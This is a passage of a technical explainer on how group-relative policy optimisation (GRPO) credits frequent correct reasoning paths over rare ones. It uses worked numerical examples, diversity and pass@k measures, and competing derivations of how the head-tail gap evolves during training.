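# How group-relative policy optimisation can favour common reasoning paths and narrow a language model's diversity

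## What are group-relative policy optimisation and reasoning diversity?

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method for training language models to reason. The model attempts the same problem several times, an automatic checker marks each final answer right or wrong, and a training step makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Reasoning diversity is the variety of ways a model reaches its answers. GRPO can reduce that variety because correct solutions that the model already produces frequently appear in more of the sampled attempts, so training reinforces them more than rare solutions that are equally correct. Researchers disagree about how strong the effect is and whether it makes a model lose abilities it had before training.

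### A language model as a distribution over traces

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far, and a sampling program draws one. Researchers call the resulting distribution over responses the model's policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

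$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $y$ is a reasoning trace, the text the model writes to reach an answer, including the answer itself, and $|y|$ is its length in tokens. Taking the logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*). Training can therefore make a trace more probable by raising the probabilities of its tokens.

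Any particular long trace is extremely improbable. If each of 1,000 tokens had a probability of 95%, the full trace would appear about once in $2\times10^{22}$ draws. A model almost never writes the same long solution twice, which makes it hard to count how many different solutions it has.

GRPO is now mostly used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the checker scores the end of the trace. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) uses a typical rule for mathematics, which gives a reward of 1 if the trace contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the checker can run tests. The reasoning that leads to the answer earns no reward by itself, so a careful derivation and a flawed one that happens to reach the right number both receive 1.

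What RLVR maximises is then the total probability of all correct traces. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, write this total as $Z(x)$ and separate it from the way the model divides it up:

$$Z(x)=\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\qquad q(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The second quantity is the within-correct distribution. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method 45% of the time and by another 15%. Then $Z$ is 0.60, and the within-correct distribution is 75% to 25%. Average reward depends only on $Z$, so a model that split the same 60% evenly between the two methods would score the same.

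### One GRPO step

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced GRPO as an alternative to proximal policy optimisation (PPO) that uses fewer computing resources. PPO usually trains a second model, about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect, and compares each response's reward with that prediction. GRPO instead compares it with the average reward of several responses to the same question, so it does not need this second model. Shao and colleagues still scored responses with a learned reward model. Using GRPO with an automatic checker became prominent with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

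A step begins with sampling. The current policy, held fixed for the moment as $\pi_{\text{old}}$, writes $G$ traces for one prompt. Each sampled trace is a rollout and the set of them is a group. Shao and colleagues drew 64 per question, while Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCo*, drew 8, a common size in academic work. The checker then gives each rollout a reward $R_i$, and the training program converts rewards into advantages:

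$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mu=\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}R_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j-\mu)^2}$$

Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, including those in false starts and filler. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Take a group of eight with seven correct. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt7/8$, or about 0.33. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of $0.125/0.33\approx+0.38$, and the single wrong one gets about −2.65. If only one of the eight is correct, the numbers swap: +2.65 for the correct rollout and −0.38 for each wrong one. Whichever outcome is unusual within its group carries the large advantage. (Software that computes $\sigma$ with $G-1$ in place of $G$ gives slightly smaller values.)

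| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one | $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

It is tempting to read −2.65 as a sign of an unusually violent update, and this is wrong. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so seven rollouts at +0.38 exactly balance one at −2.65. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the total for right-or-wrong rewards. Leaving aside clipping and any correction for length, the group's update is

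$$g=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

where $\bar s_+$ is the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct rollouts, $\bar s_-$ is the same average over the wrong ones, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation from the advantage formula. The update moves the model away from its average failure and towards its average success. The multiplier is largest for an even split and the same for seven-of-eight as for one-of-eight.

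The model learns nothing from a group in which all rewards are equal, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is therefore zero (implementations add a tiny constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero). Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, calls this "advantage collapse". Such groups are common. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the answers in a group of $G$ are all right or all wrong with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, this is under 1% at $p=0.5$ but about 66% at $p=0.95$. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the overall share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight.

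The last part of the step changes the parameters. For token $t$ of rollout $i$, let $p^{\text{new}}_{i,t}$ be its probability under the current policy and $p^{\text{old}}_{i,t}$ its probability when the program sampled it. The importance ratio is

$$r_{i,t}=\frac{p^{\text{new}}_{i,t}}{p^{\text{old}}_{i,t}}$$

and the objective that gradient ascent increases is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\!\big(r_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}\right]$$

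The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and the minimum removes the incentive to push the token's probability further in the direction the advantage favours. With the common setting $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token sampled at probability 0.30 in a correct rollout gets no further push once it reaches 0.36. In a wrong rollout, the downward push stops at 0.24. On the first update after sampling, the two policies are identical and every ratio is 1, so clipping matters only when training reuses the same rollouts for several updates. Shao and colleagues made one update per batch, while Yu and colleagues (2025) made sixteen in *DAPO*.

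The optional final term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before reinforcement learning. This divergence is zero when the two models' distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Shao and colleagues estimated it token by token as $\rho-\log\rho-1$, with $\rho=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, and set $\beta$ to 0.04. Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty is useful mainly with a learned reward model, which is reliable only on text resembling its training data. A rule-based checker does not have this weakness, so they omit the term, as do Yu and colleagues.

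Several variants change parts of this recipe. Dr. GRPO, from Liu and colleagues, drops the division by $\sigma$ and the division by $|y_i|$. Dividing by $\sigma$ gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never solves. Dividing by $|y_i|$ reinforces each token of a short correct trace more than each token of a long one, and penalises each token of a long wrong trace less than each token of a short one. DAPO raises the upper clipping limit to 1.28 and keeps sampling until the batch contains no unanimous groups. CISPO, which *MiniMax-M1* (2025) introduced, caps the importance ratio itself, so that a token beyond the limit still contributes to the gradient. These methods are standard in 2026. Bay and Yearick count GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO among the most popular ways of training models to reason, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a family of models trained with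 CISPO. They are often one of several training stages. According to Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, many of this year's recipes train separate specialists by reinforcement learning and then merge them into one model by distillation, in which a student model learns to match its teachers' token probabilities.

The variants, like the original, give every correct rollout in a group the same advantage, whether its approach appears once or seven times.

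### Three levels of diversity

Diversity can mean variety among tokens, whole traces, or ways of solving a problem, and a model can lose one kind while keeping another.

At the level of tokens the usual measure is entropy, the spread of the model's next-token distribution:

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid x,\,y_{<t})\,\log\pi_\theta(v\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and researchers usually report the average over positions. With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. Measuring entropy during training takes little compute, but the measure doesn't distinguish a choice between "so" and "therefore" from a choice between algebra and geometry. Lochab and colleagues note that a model can stay uncertain from token to token while its finished solutions narrow to a few.

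Trace-level measures compare wording. Distinct-2 is the number of different pairs of adjacent words in a set of traces, divided by the total number of pairs. "Add the two numbers" and "add the two fractions" contain six pairs, four of them different, which gives 0.67; two identical copies would give 0.50. Self-BLEU scores how much each trace overlaps with the others in short word sequences, then averages the scores. As rollouts grow alike, Distinct-2 falls and Self-BLEU rises. Both depend on phrasing, so the same proof worded two ways can look diverse, while different proofs that share stock phrases can look similar.

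The most important level for reasoning is the solution form, a set of traces that solve a problem in the same way. Park and colleagues point out that because exact duplicates are so rare, deciding which traces count as the same requires a criterion from outside the text. Lochab and colleagues define a solution in their theory as a cluster of traces with the same underlying strategy, and in their experiments they measure diversity among the equations that correct traces contain. A researcher can then count the clusters or compute the entropy of the within-correct distribution over them. The result depends on how finely the criterion separates traces, so two traces that one study treats as different solution forms may count as the same form in another.

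A different kind of measure ignores the text and asks only whether repeated attempts succeed. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$, pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, $1-(1-p)^k$. The true $p$ is unknown, and plugging in an observed success rate gives too low a figure on average. The standard remedy, from Chen and colleagues' 2021 work on code generation, is to draw $n\ge k$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

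$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all selections of $k$ attempts that contain no correct attempt. With one success in ten attempts, the estimate of pass@5 is 0.50, whereas the plug-in formula gives 0.41. Researchers average the estimates over a set of problems. The average is ordinary accuracy at $k=1$, and at large $k$ it measures coverage, the share of problems that the model can solve given many attempts.

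### Sharpening, diversity loss and loss of coverage

Papers on this subject often conflate three claims. Sharpening means that probability moves towards responses the model already favoured. Diversity loss means that traces become less varied, either among all of them or among the correct ones. Loss of coverage means that pass@k falls at large $k$.

An invented example shows how they can differ. A model solves problem A, a quadratic equation, by factoring in half of its attempts and by the quadratic formula in a quarter. The remaining quarter produce many different wrong answers, each of them rare. Problem B has one workable method, which the model finds in 5% of attempts. Four hypothetical training runs start from this model. The table gives the probabilities after each run, with pass@k averaged over the two problems.

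| Run | A: factoring | A: formula | A: wrong | B: correct | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Even gain | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Factoring takes over | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Formula takes over | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| B lost | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

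Sharpening raises the probability of both common solutions in the same proportion and makes rare errors less likely. Variety among all traces falls because most of the varied wrong answers disappear, but the correct traces keep their two-to-one split. A report of lost diversity is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which traces were measured.

When factoring takes over, the model sharpens and loses diversity among its correct solutions, but coverage stays the same. When the formula takes over, the model loses just as much diversity, but it would be odd to call this sharpening because probability has moved to the method the model had favoured less. In the run that loses B, suppose the missing 5% goes to wrong answers the model had hardly ever given. Coverage then drops by half without any sharpening, and the variety of traces, if anything, increases.

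The even gain and the two takeovers have the same pass@k at every $k$, because pass@k on a problem depends only on $Z$. A steady score at large $k$ is therefore not evidence that rare solutions have survived, and a falling score does not show which solutions were lost. This is one source of the debate over what falling pass@k after reinforcement learning means. In a real model, losing a method on one problem can also affect other problems. The quadratic formula works even on equations that do not factor neatly, so a model that has stopped using it on problem A, where it was not needed, may fail on another problem where no other method works.

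## Why do frequent correct solutions receive more credit than rare ones?

GRPO gives every correct rollout in a group the same advantage, so a solution form collects more credit simply by appearing more often. Cao, Wen and Chen (2026), in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, write out the sum. Let $A^+$ be the advantage that the correct rollouts share, and let $n$ of them use the solution form $S$. The total credit of $S$ is then

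$$M(S)=\sum_{i\in S}\hat A_i=n\,A^+,\qquad A^+=\frac{1-\mu}{\sigma}=\sqrt{\frac{G-m}{m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of correct rollouts in the group of $G$. Credit here means the coefficient on the gradient of the log-probability. It measures how hard the update pushes, which is not the same as how far the probability moves.

The earlier group of eight rollouts, seven of them correct, could be attempts to solve $x^2-5x+6=0$. Four of the correct rollouts factor the expression, two use the quadratic formula and one completes the square. The last column of the table gives the average over many groups from a model that produces these three solutions 50%, 25% and 12.5% of the time and fails the remaining 12.5% of the time.

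| Rollouts | Count | Advantage of each | Total credit in this group | Average total over many groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, factoring | 4 | +0.38 | +1.51 | +1.13 |
| Correct, formula | 2 | +0.38 | +0.76 | +0.57 |
| Correct, completing the square | 1 | +0.38 | +0.38 | +0.28 |
| Wrong | 1 | −2.65 | −2.65 | −1.98 |

Each factoring rollout receives no more credit than the one that completes the square, and the 4:2:1 imbalance appears only when credit is added up by method.

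Lochab and colleagues derive the corresponding average. A solution that the policy produces with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ appears $G\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ times in an average group, so its expected contribution to the update is

$$A^+\cdot G\cdot\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Their proof treats $A^+$ as a constant, although it varies between groups with the number of correct rollouts. This variation changes the amount of credit but not how it is divided among correct solutions. However many rollouts are correct, a solution's expected share of them equals its share of the within-correct distribution. In the example, about 34% of groups are entirely correct and produce no credit, which lowers the averages in the last column below the single-group totals but keeps their ratio at 4:2:1.

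Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, show that the total positive credit in a group is $G\sigma$. For a group of eight rollouts, this is 2.65 when seven are correct and 4.00 when four are. A solution form that makes up half of the correct rollouts gets half of that credit in either case.

This frequency-dependent reinforcement does not come from dividing by $\sigma$. Without that division, as in Dr. GRPO, the three totals would be 0.50, 0.25 and 0.125. It comes from the objective. The gradient of the total probability of success is

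$$\nabla_\theta Z(x)=\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

and each correct solution already enters this sum in proportion to its probability. Sampling a group is a way of estimating the sum. A program that could compute it exactly, with no sampling, would give factoring the same fourfold weight. Cao and colleagues accept that the allocation is consistent with maximising expected reward. Their objection is that it suits a user who draws one answer better than a user who draws hundreds.

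The original GRPO objective also divides by length, which this count leaves out. The coefficient on a whole trace's log-probability is then $A^+/|y|$, so four copies of an 800-token derivation have the same total weight as one copy of a 200-token shortcut. Dividing by length can therefore reduce a rare method's disadvantage if its solutions are shorter than the common ones, but increases it if they are longer.

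### Common and rare wrong answers

The same multiplication applies to wrong answers, but with a negative advantage, so common errors receive a larger total penalty than rare ones. Suppose five rollouts in a group of eight are correct, two make the same sign error, and one misreads the question. Each wrong rollout gets an advantage of −1.29, so the sign error receives a total of −2.58 and the misreading receives −1.29.

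GRPO penalises an incorrect rollout more heavily when fewer rollouts in its group fail. Among eight rollouts, the same mistake receives seven times the penalty when it is the only failure as when it is one of seven failures. The penalty depends on how many rollouts failed, not on whether they failed in the same way, so training does not single out unusual mistakes. A claim such as "GRPO suppresses infrequent incorrect traces" is therefore true only if "infrequent" describes failure in general.

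Mistakes that do not turn up in the group get no penalty. Yu, Chen and colleagues show this in a simplified model in which every possible response $y$ has its own logit $h_y$, the unnormalised score that the softmax function turns into a probability. Extending their formula to responses that occur $n_y$ times, one update of step size $\eta$ changes the logit by

$$\Delta h_y=\eta\Big(n_y\hat A_y-\pi_y\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i\Big)=\eta\,n_y\hat A_y$$

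The second term is zero because the advantages in a group sum to zero. When $n_y=0$, the whole expression is zero, whether the unsampled solution is correct or incorrect.

A response's probability can change even when its logit doesn't, because all the probabilities must add up to one. Suppose that on a harder problem the model makes one particular mistake 60% of the time, answers correctly 20% of the time, and spreads the other 20% over many rare errors. The sampled group contains six copies of the common mistake and two correct rollouts. With a step size of 0.1, the correct answer rises from 20% to about 31% and the common mistake falls from 60% to 47%. The rare errors rise from 20% to 22%, although none were sampled, because the update pushes down the common mistake. On an easy problem, unsampled responses usually lose probability instead, because the correct solutions that gain are also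 the common ones and take probability from everything else.

### Traces that never repeat

The arithmetic so far has treated the four factoring rollouts as one solution sampled four times, but real traces hardly ever repeat word for word. If only identical texts count as the same solution, the seven correct rollouts are seven different solutions, each sampled once and given a credit of 0.38, and the imbalance disappears.

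The frequency argument applies to language models only if two further conditions hold. There must be a way to tell which traces share a solution form, and reinforcing some traces of a form must raise the probability of the others, including unsampled ones. Lochab and colleagues assume both when their theory treats a whole cluster of traces as one solution.

Whether reinforcement spreads within a cluster depends on the model's parameters, which all traces share. Yu, Chen and colleagues approximate the effect of one update on an unsampled trace $u$ as

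$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(u\mid x)\approx\eta\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i\,K(u,y_i)$$

where $K(u,y_i)$ is the inner product of the two traces' log-probability gradients. It is positive when a parameter change that makes $y_i$ more likely also makes $u$ more likely.

Suppose, to keep things simple, that $K$ equals $k_{\text{same}}$ for two traces of the same form and $k_{\text{other}}$ for any other pair. Because the advantages sum to zero, the part of $K$ common to all pairs cancels. If every sampled trace of $u$'s form is correct, what is left is

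$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(u\mid x)\approx\eta\,(k_{\text{same}}-k_{\text{other}})\;n\,A^+$$

So the product of count and advantage reappears, multiplied by how much more closely traces align with their own form than with other forms. If reinforcing a factoring trace raises the probability of other factoring traces no more than that of quadratic-formula traces, having four factoring traces makes no difference.

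Yu, Chen and colleagues assume that an unsampled trace's alignment with the sampled ones is uncorrelated with their advantages, and conclude that its expected change is about zero. The frequency argument holds only if that assumption is false. It is false if an unsampled factoring trace resembles the sampled factoring traces and most of those were correct. Such resemblance seems likely for traces that share an opening and a sequence of steps, but neither derivation establishes how large the excess alignment is in a trained model, which has to be measured.

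Failed attempts complicate things further. Suppose the one wrong rollout in the seven-of-eight group was also a factoring attempt, spoiled by an arithmetic slip at the end. Its opening lines may match those of the successful attempts token for token. Training pushes those shared tokens up four times by 0.38 and down once by 2.65, a net push of −1.13, while the formula and completing the square keep their positive totals. More generally, a method that appears $n$ times and succeeds in a fraction $s$ of its attempts collects

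$$\frac{n\,(s-\mu)}{\sigma}$$

when the sum includes its failures. It is positive only if the method succeeds more often than the group as a whole. Cao and colleagues count only correct rollouts, so their solution form is "factoring, carried out correctly" and not factoring as such. For the tokens that choose the method, a high count enlarges the push, but the method's relative success rate decides its direction.

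### Which traces count as the same?

*Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quadratic equation as an example. One trace applies the formula and writes out $\sqrt{25-24}$ before simplifying, while another goes straight to $(5\pm1)/2$. Measures of token entropy or text-embedding distance can count these traces as diverse, although only factoring would be a different route.

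The credit totals depend on how solutions are grouped. Counting the formula and completing the square as one method changes the ratio from 4:2:1 to 4:3, with credits of 1.51 and 1.13. Splitting factoring into two styles of presentation gives 2:2:2:1, so no group is clearly the most common.

Park and colleagues use likelihood as a stand-in for frequency instead of grouping traces. A trace's raw probability is unsuitable because it shrinks with every added token, so they take the geometric mean of its token probabilities. If that mean is 0.95, multiplying it by a group size of eight gives an "expected count" of 7.6, even for a long trace that will almost never recur. The count is therefore meaningful only as a relative score that ranks predictable traces above surprising ones.

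A trace's likelihood can mislead even as a relative score. Suppose a model always writes the quadratic formula in nearly the same words but words its factoring solutions in hundreds of different ways. Each factoring trace is then less likely than each formula trace, even if the model factors more often, so a likelihood score marks the common method as rare. The same applies to the ranking in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025), which orders correct samples by their probability under the model, and to the training method that Lochab and colleagues propose. Their theory is about clusters of traces, but their method weights each correct rollout by its own likelihood relative to the others in the group.

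Cao and colleagues look for keywords instead. Their program cuts each correct trace into steps and gives each step at most one of 27 labels, triggered by symbols such as a square root or by phrases such as "substitute" or "Case 1". It discards labels that appear in more than three quarters of the group's correct traces and counts the rest. Two traces are linked if the cosine similarity of their label counts is at least 0.5, and every set of connected traces becomes a cluster. This is cheap and repeatable, and it has three visible blind spots:

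- Order is lost. Substituting and then splitting into cases gives the same counts as doing it the other way round.
- Clusters can chain together. If one trace has only label A, another has A and B, and a third has only B, the middle trace has a similarity of 0.71 to each of the others, and all three land in one cluster although the outer two have nothing in common.
- The labels are coarse in places. The phrases "quadratic formula", "complete square" and "factor" all trigger a single label, so the program can tell these methods apart only by side evidence, such as a square root or a discriminant.

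During training, the program found an average of 2.25 clusters in each group of 64 rollouts. That number depends partly on the settings. In a later check on 30 competition problems, raising the similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 increased the average from 1.64 to 2.86.

A control experiment by Cao and colleagues gives some idea of how much the content of the clusters matters. They trained one model with extra weight on rare keyword clusters, and another with the same weighting rule but with traces assigned to clusters at random. They measured pass@k on 90 competition problems, averaged over budgets of up to 128 attempts. Ordinary GRPO scored 32.6, random clusters 34.1 and keyword clusters 36.2, so about two fifths of the gain came without meaningful grouping. The remaining 2.1 points suggest that the keywords capture something real, but the evidence is weak because, in a separate comparison,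 three keyword-cluster runs that differed only in random seed ranged from 33.9 to 37.0.

Grouping solutions with an AI judge comes closest to what a mathematician would mean by "the same solution". Hu and colleagues give a larger model from the same family all eight rollouts for a problem and ask it to group them by core idea, ignoring variable names, algebraic rearrangement and verbosity. Unlike Cao and colleagues, they count wrong rollouts in a group's size, so a correct rollout can be treated as common because many failed attempts used its method. The groups depend on how the judge interprets "core idea" and how much of each rollout it reads. When Cao and colleagues rebuilt the method with less compute, their judge received 64 solutions at once, each cut to its first 200 and last 500 characters, so it could not have seen a change of method in the middle of a long derivation. If the program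 could not parse the judge's reply, it put all the solutions into one group.

Openings are simpler to test because credit for identical tokens in identical contexts adds up without any need to define when two traces are similar. Park and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts per problem at successive stages of GRPO training and compared the first 300 characters. The share of unique openings fell from nearly 1.0 to 0.66. Even if whole traces almost never repeat, some had the same first 300 characters by the end of that run. A shared opening does not prove a shared method, because the first 300 characters may do little more than restate the problem. Traces that open differently can also use the same method, such as factoring.

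Even with a perfect grouping, whether common solutions pull further ahead depends on how an update turns credit into probability, not just on their larger total of credit. If probability rose in proportion to credit, factoring would start four times as likely as completing the square and gain four times as much, so the ratio between them would stay at 4:1. A rare solution can also become more likely even though it receives less credit than a common one. When He, Fried and Welleck made two or three optimisation passes over each batch of rollouts, the bias towards high-probability solutions remained, but the stronger overall push also made low-probability correct solutions more likely.

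## Does more credit widen the gap between frequent and rare solutions?

Lochab and colleagues prove that GRPO keeps widening the gap between a common correct solution and a rare one, whereas Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, derive that the ratio between the two does not change. Both derivations are sound under their own assumptions, and they disagree because they measure the size of an update differently.

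The dispute is about the head-tail gap, the probability of a common correct solution divided by that of a rare one. It is easiest to examine with unlimited samples, when each solution's share of the group equals its probability. Small groups add two separate effects, random drift and missed solutions.

### The reward has no preferred split

Average reward depends only on $Z$, the total probability of all correct solutions. Lochab and colleagues prove that every policy that never gives a wrong answer earns the maximum average reward of 1. A model that always solves quadratics by factoring, one that always uses the quadratic formula and one that alternates between the two are therefore all optimal if their answers are always correct.

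Once a policy is always correct, the gradient is zero and training stops changing the split between frequent and rare solutions. The final split therefore depends on the model's starting point and the path training took. The theorem does not show that training narrows the model's diversity, because an objective that doesn't depend on the split is compatible with a gap that grows, stays constant or shrinks. Predicting which happens requires modelling the updates themselves.

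### Updates that move logits

The simplest such model gives every solution its own logit and takes plain gradient steps. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) writes out the effect of a single sampled response $c$ with advantage $A$ and step size $\eta$:

$$\Delta z_c=\eta\,(1-\pi_c)\,A,\qquad \Delta z_o=-\eta\,\pi_o\,A\quad\text{for every other response } o$$

With one sample, reinforcing a response also lowers the logits of all the others. In a GRPO group, the advantages sum to zero, so these effects cancel and the logit of an unsampled solution does not change. Lochab and colleagues infer that the solution's probability must fall, but it can also rise, as in the earlier example of a common mistake.

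With unlimited samples, averaging over the group leaves a change of $\eta\,\pi_i\hat A_i$ in the logit of solution $i$. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so for a common correct solution 1 and a rare correct solution 2,

$$\Delta\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}=\eta\,A^+\,(\pi_1-\pi_2)$$

Lochab and colleagues get an extra factor of the group size because they add up rollouts instead of averaging them. The right-hand side is positive whenever solution 1 is more common, so the gap widens.

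Suppose a model can give only three responses to a problem: a common correct solution with probability 0.4, a rare correct one with 0.1, and a wrong answer with 0.5. To keep the numbers simple, let the advantage be the reward minus the mean, as in Dr. GRPO. It is then +0.5 for both correct solutions and −0.5 for the wrong answer. With a step size of 1, the logits change by

- $0.4\times0.5=+0.20$ for the common solution,
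- $0.1\times0.5=+0.05$ for the rare one, and
- $0.5\times(-0.5)=-0.25$ for the wrong answer.

Converting back to probabilities gives about 0.497, 0.107 and 0.396. The gap has grown from 4 to 4.65, although the rare solution has also risen from 10% to 10.7%. Probability moved from the wrong answer to both correct solutions, with more going to the common one. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is 0.5 here, doubles the advantages and raises the gap to 5.40 after one step.

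Whether the rare solution becomes more likely depends on how much probability the model initially gives to wrong answers. If the model had started with 70% on the common solution, 5% on the rare one and 25% on wrong answers, the same kind of step would have lowered the rare solution to 4.6%.

### How far the gap can grow

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the result for continuous gradient ascent, the limit of many very small steps, in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They treat a model as a weighted mixture of fixed behaviours, with one logit controlling each weight. The weight of every behaviour that earns less than the highest reward tends to zero. If two behaviours tie for the highest reward but start with different weights, the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller strictly increases. The theorem requires that the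 rewards are not all equal, since otherwise the weights don't change.

For the three-response example, it is possible to calculate the gap at any level of accuracy. Along the continuous path, the rate at which a correct solution's logit rises is proportional to its probability, and therefore to $e^{z}$. It follows that $e^{-z}$ falls at the same rate for both correct solutions, so the difference between them stays constant:

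$$e^{-z_2}-e^{-z_1}=\frac1{0.1}-\frac1{0.4}=7.5$$

Here the initial logits are the logarithms of the initial probabilities, and the logit changes sum to zero. These two conditions determine the whole path. The table's last column shows how fast the logarithm of the gap grows at each point, per unit of step size, with GRPO's usual advantages.

| Accuracy | Common correct | Rare correct | Head-tail gap | Speed of growth |
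|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.400 | 0.100 | 4.0 | 0.30 |
| 67% | 0.562 | 0.108 | 5.2 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.816 | 0.084 | 9.8 | 0.24 |
| 95% | 0.885 | 0.065 | 13.7 | 0.19 |
| 99% | 0.958 | 0.032 | 30 | 0.09 |
| 99.9% | 0.988 | 0.011 | 93 | 0.03 |

The rare solution's probability rises to a peak of about 10.8%, then declines, falling below its original 10% when accuracy passes about 81%. By then, wrong answers have little probability left to redistribute, so the common solution takes part of its gain from the rare one. The common solution's probability eventually approaches 100%, because its logit rises without bound while the constant difference of 7.5 keeps the rare solution's logit below a fixed level.

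Lochab and colleagues describe the divergence as accelerating, because a wider gap produces a larger difference in credit. This relies on the constant $A^+$ in their proof. With unlimited samples, the actual value is

$$A^+=\sqrt{\frac{1-Z}{Z}}$$

which is 1 at 50% accuracy, 0.33 at 90% and 0.03 at 99.9%. In the example, growth speeds up slightly at the beginning and then slows down, because the advantage shrinks faster than the difference in probabilities grows. As the model approaches perfect accuracy, correct rollouts stop being better than average and there is hardly any credit left to distribute unequally.

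The theorem that one solution ends up with all the probability therefore doesn't describe a training run of ordinary length well. A run that stops at 90% accuracy on this problem ends with a gap of about 10, not an infinite one. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how quickly the model's probabilities change but not the values they pass through, so on a single problem GRPO and Dr. GRPO would have the same gap at the same accuracy.

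Lochab and colleagues also simulated the process on a small scale, using a softmax policy over a short list of outputs, three of them correct. During training, the log-ratio between the dominant and the minority correct outputs rose, and probability ended up on the output that had been most likely at the start. This confirms that the mechanism works under sampling. However, the simulation assumes a separate logit for each solution, so it does not test whether that assumption suits a language model.

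### Updates that move relative probabilities

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar describe training with the replicator equation, which biologists use for populations in which types with above-average fitness spread:

$$\dot p_i=p_i\,\big(F_i-\bar F\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of trace $i$, $F_i$ is its score, and $\bar F$ is the average score under the current policy. A score of 0.1 above average means growth of 10% per unit of time, however common the trace is. Subtracting the equations for two traces gives

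$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_1}{p_2}=F_1-F_2$$

GRPO scores all correct traces equally, so the right-hand side is zero and the gap doesn't change. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar call this "proportional curation". They don't consider it safe for diversity, because nothing restores the original proportions if random variation shifts them.

In the example, a relative step of size 1 multiplies both correct solutions by $e^{0.5}$ and the wrong answer by $e^{-0.5}$ before rescaling:

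| | Common correct | Rare correct | Wrong | Head-tail gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 4.00 |
| Step in logits | 0.497 | 0.107 | 0.396 | 4.65 |
| Step in relative probability | 0.585 | 0.146 | 0.269 | 4.00 |

The relative step also raises accuracy more, to 73% instead of 60%, so the two rows do not compare equal amounts of learning. The contrast is larger at equal accuracy, because the gap is about 5.9 when small logit steps reach 73%.

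### Why the two results differ

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, had already worked out the relation between these two kinds of update, in research on training programs to play games. When a policy is a softmax over logits, an ordinary policy-gradient step changes the logit of action $a$ by

$$\eta\,\pi(a)\,\big[u(a)-\bar u\big]$$

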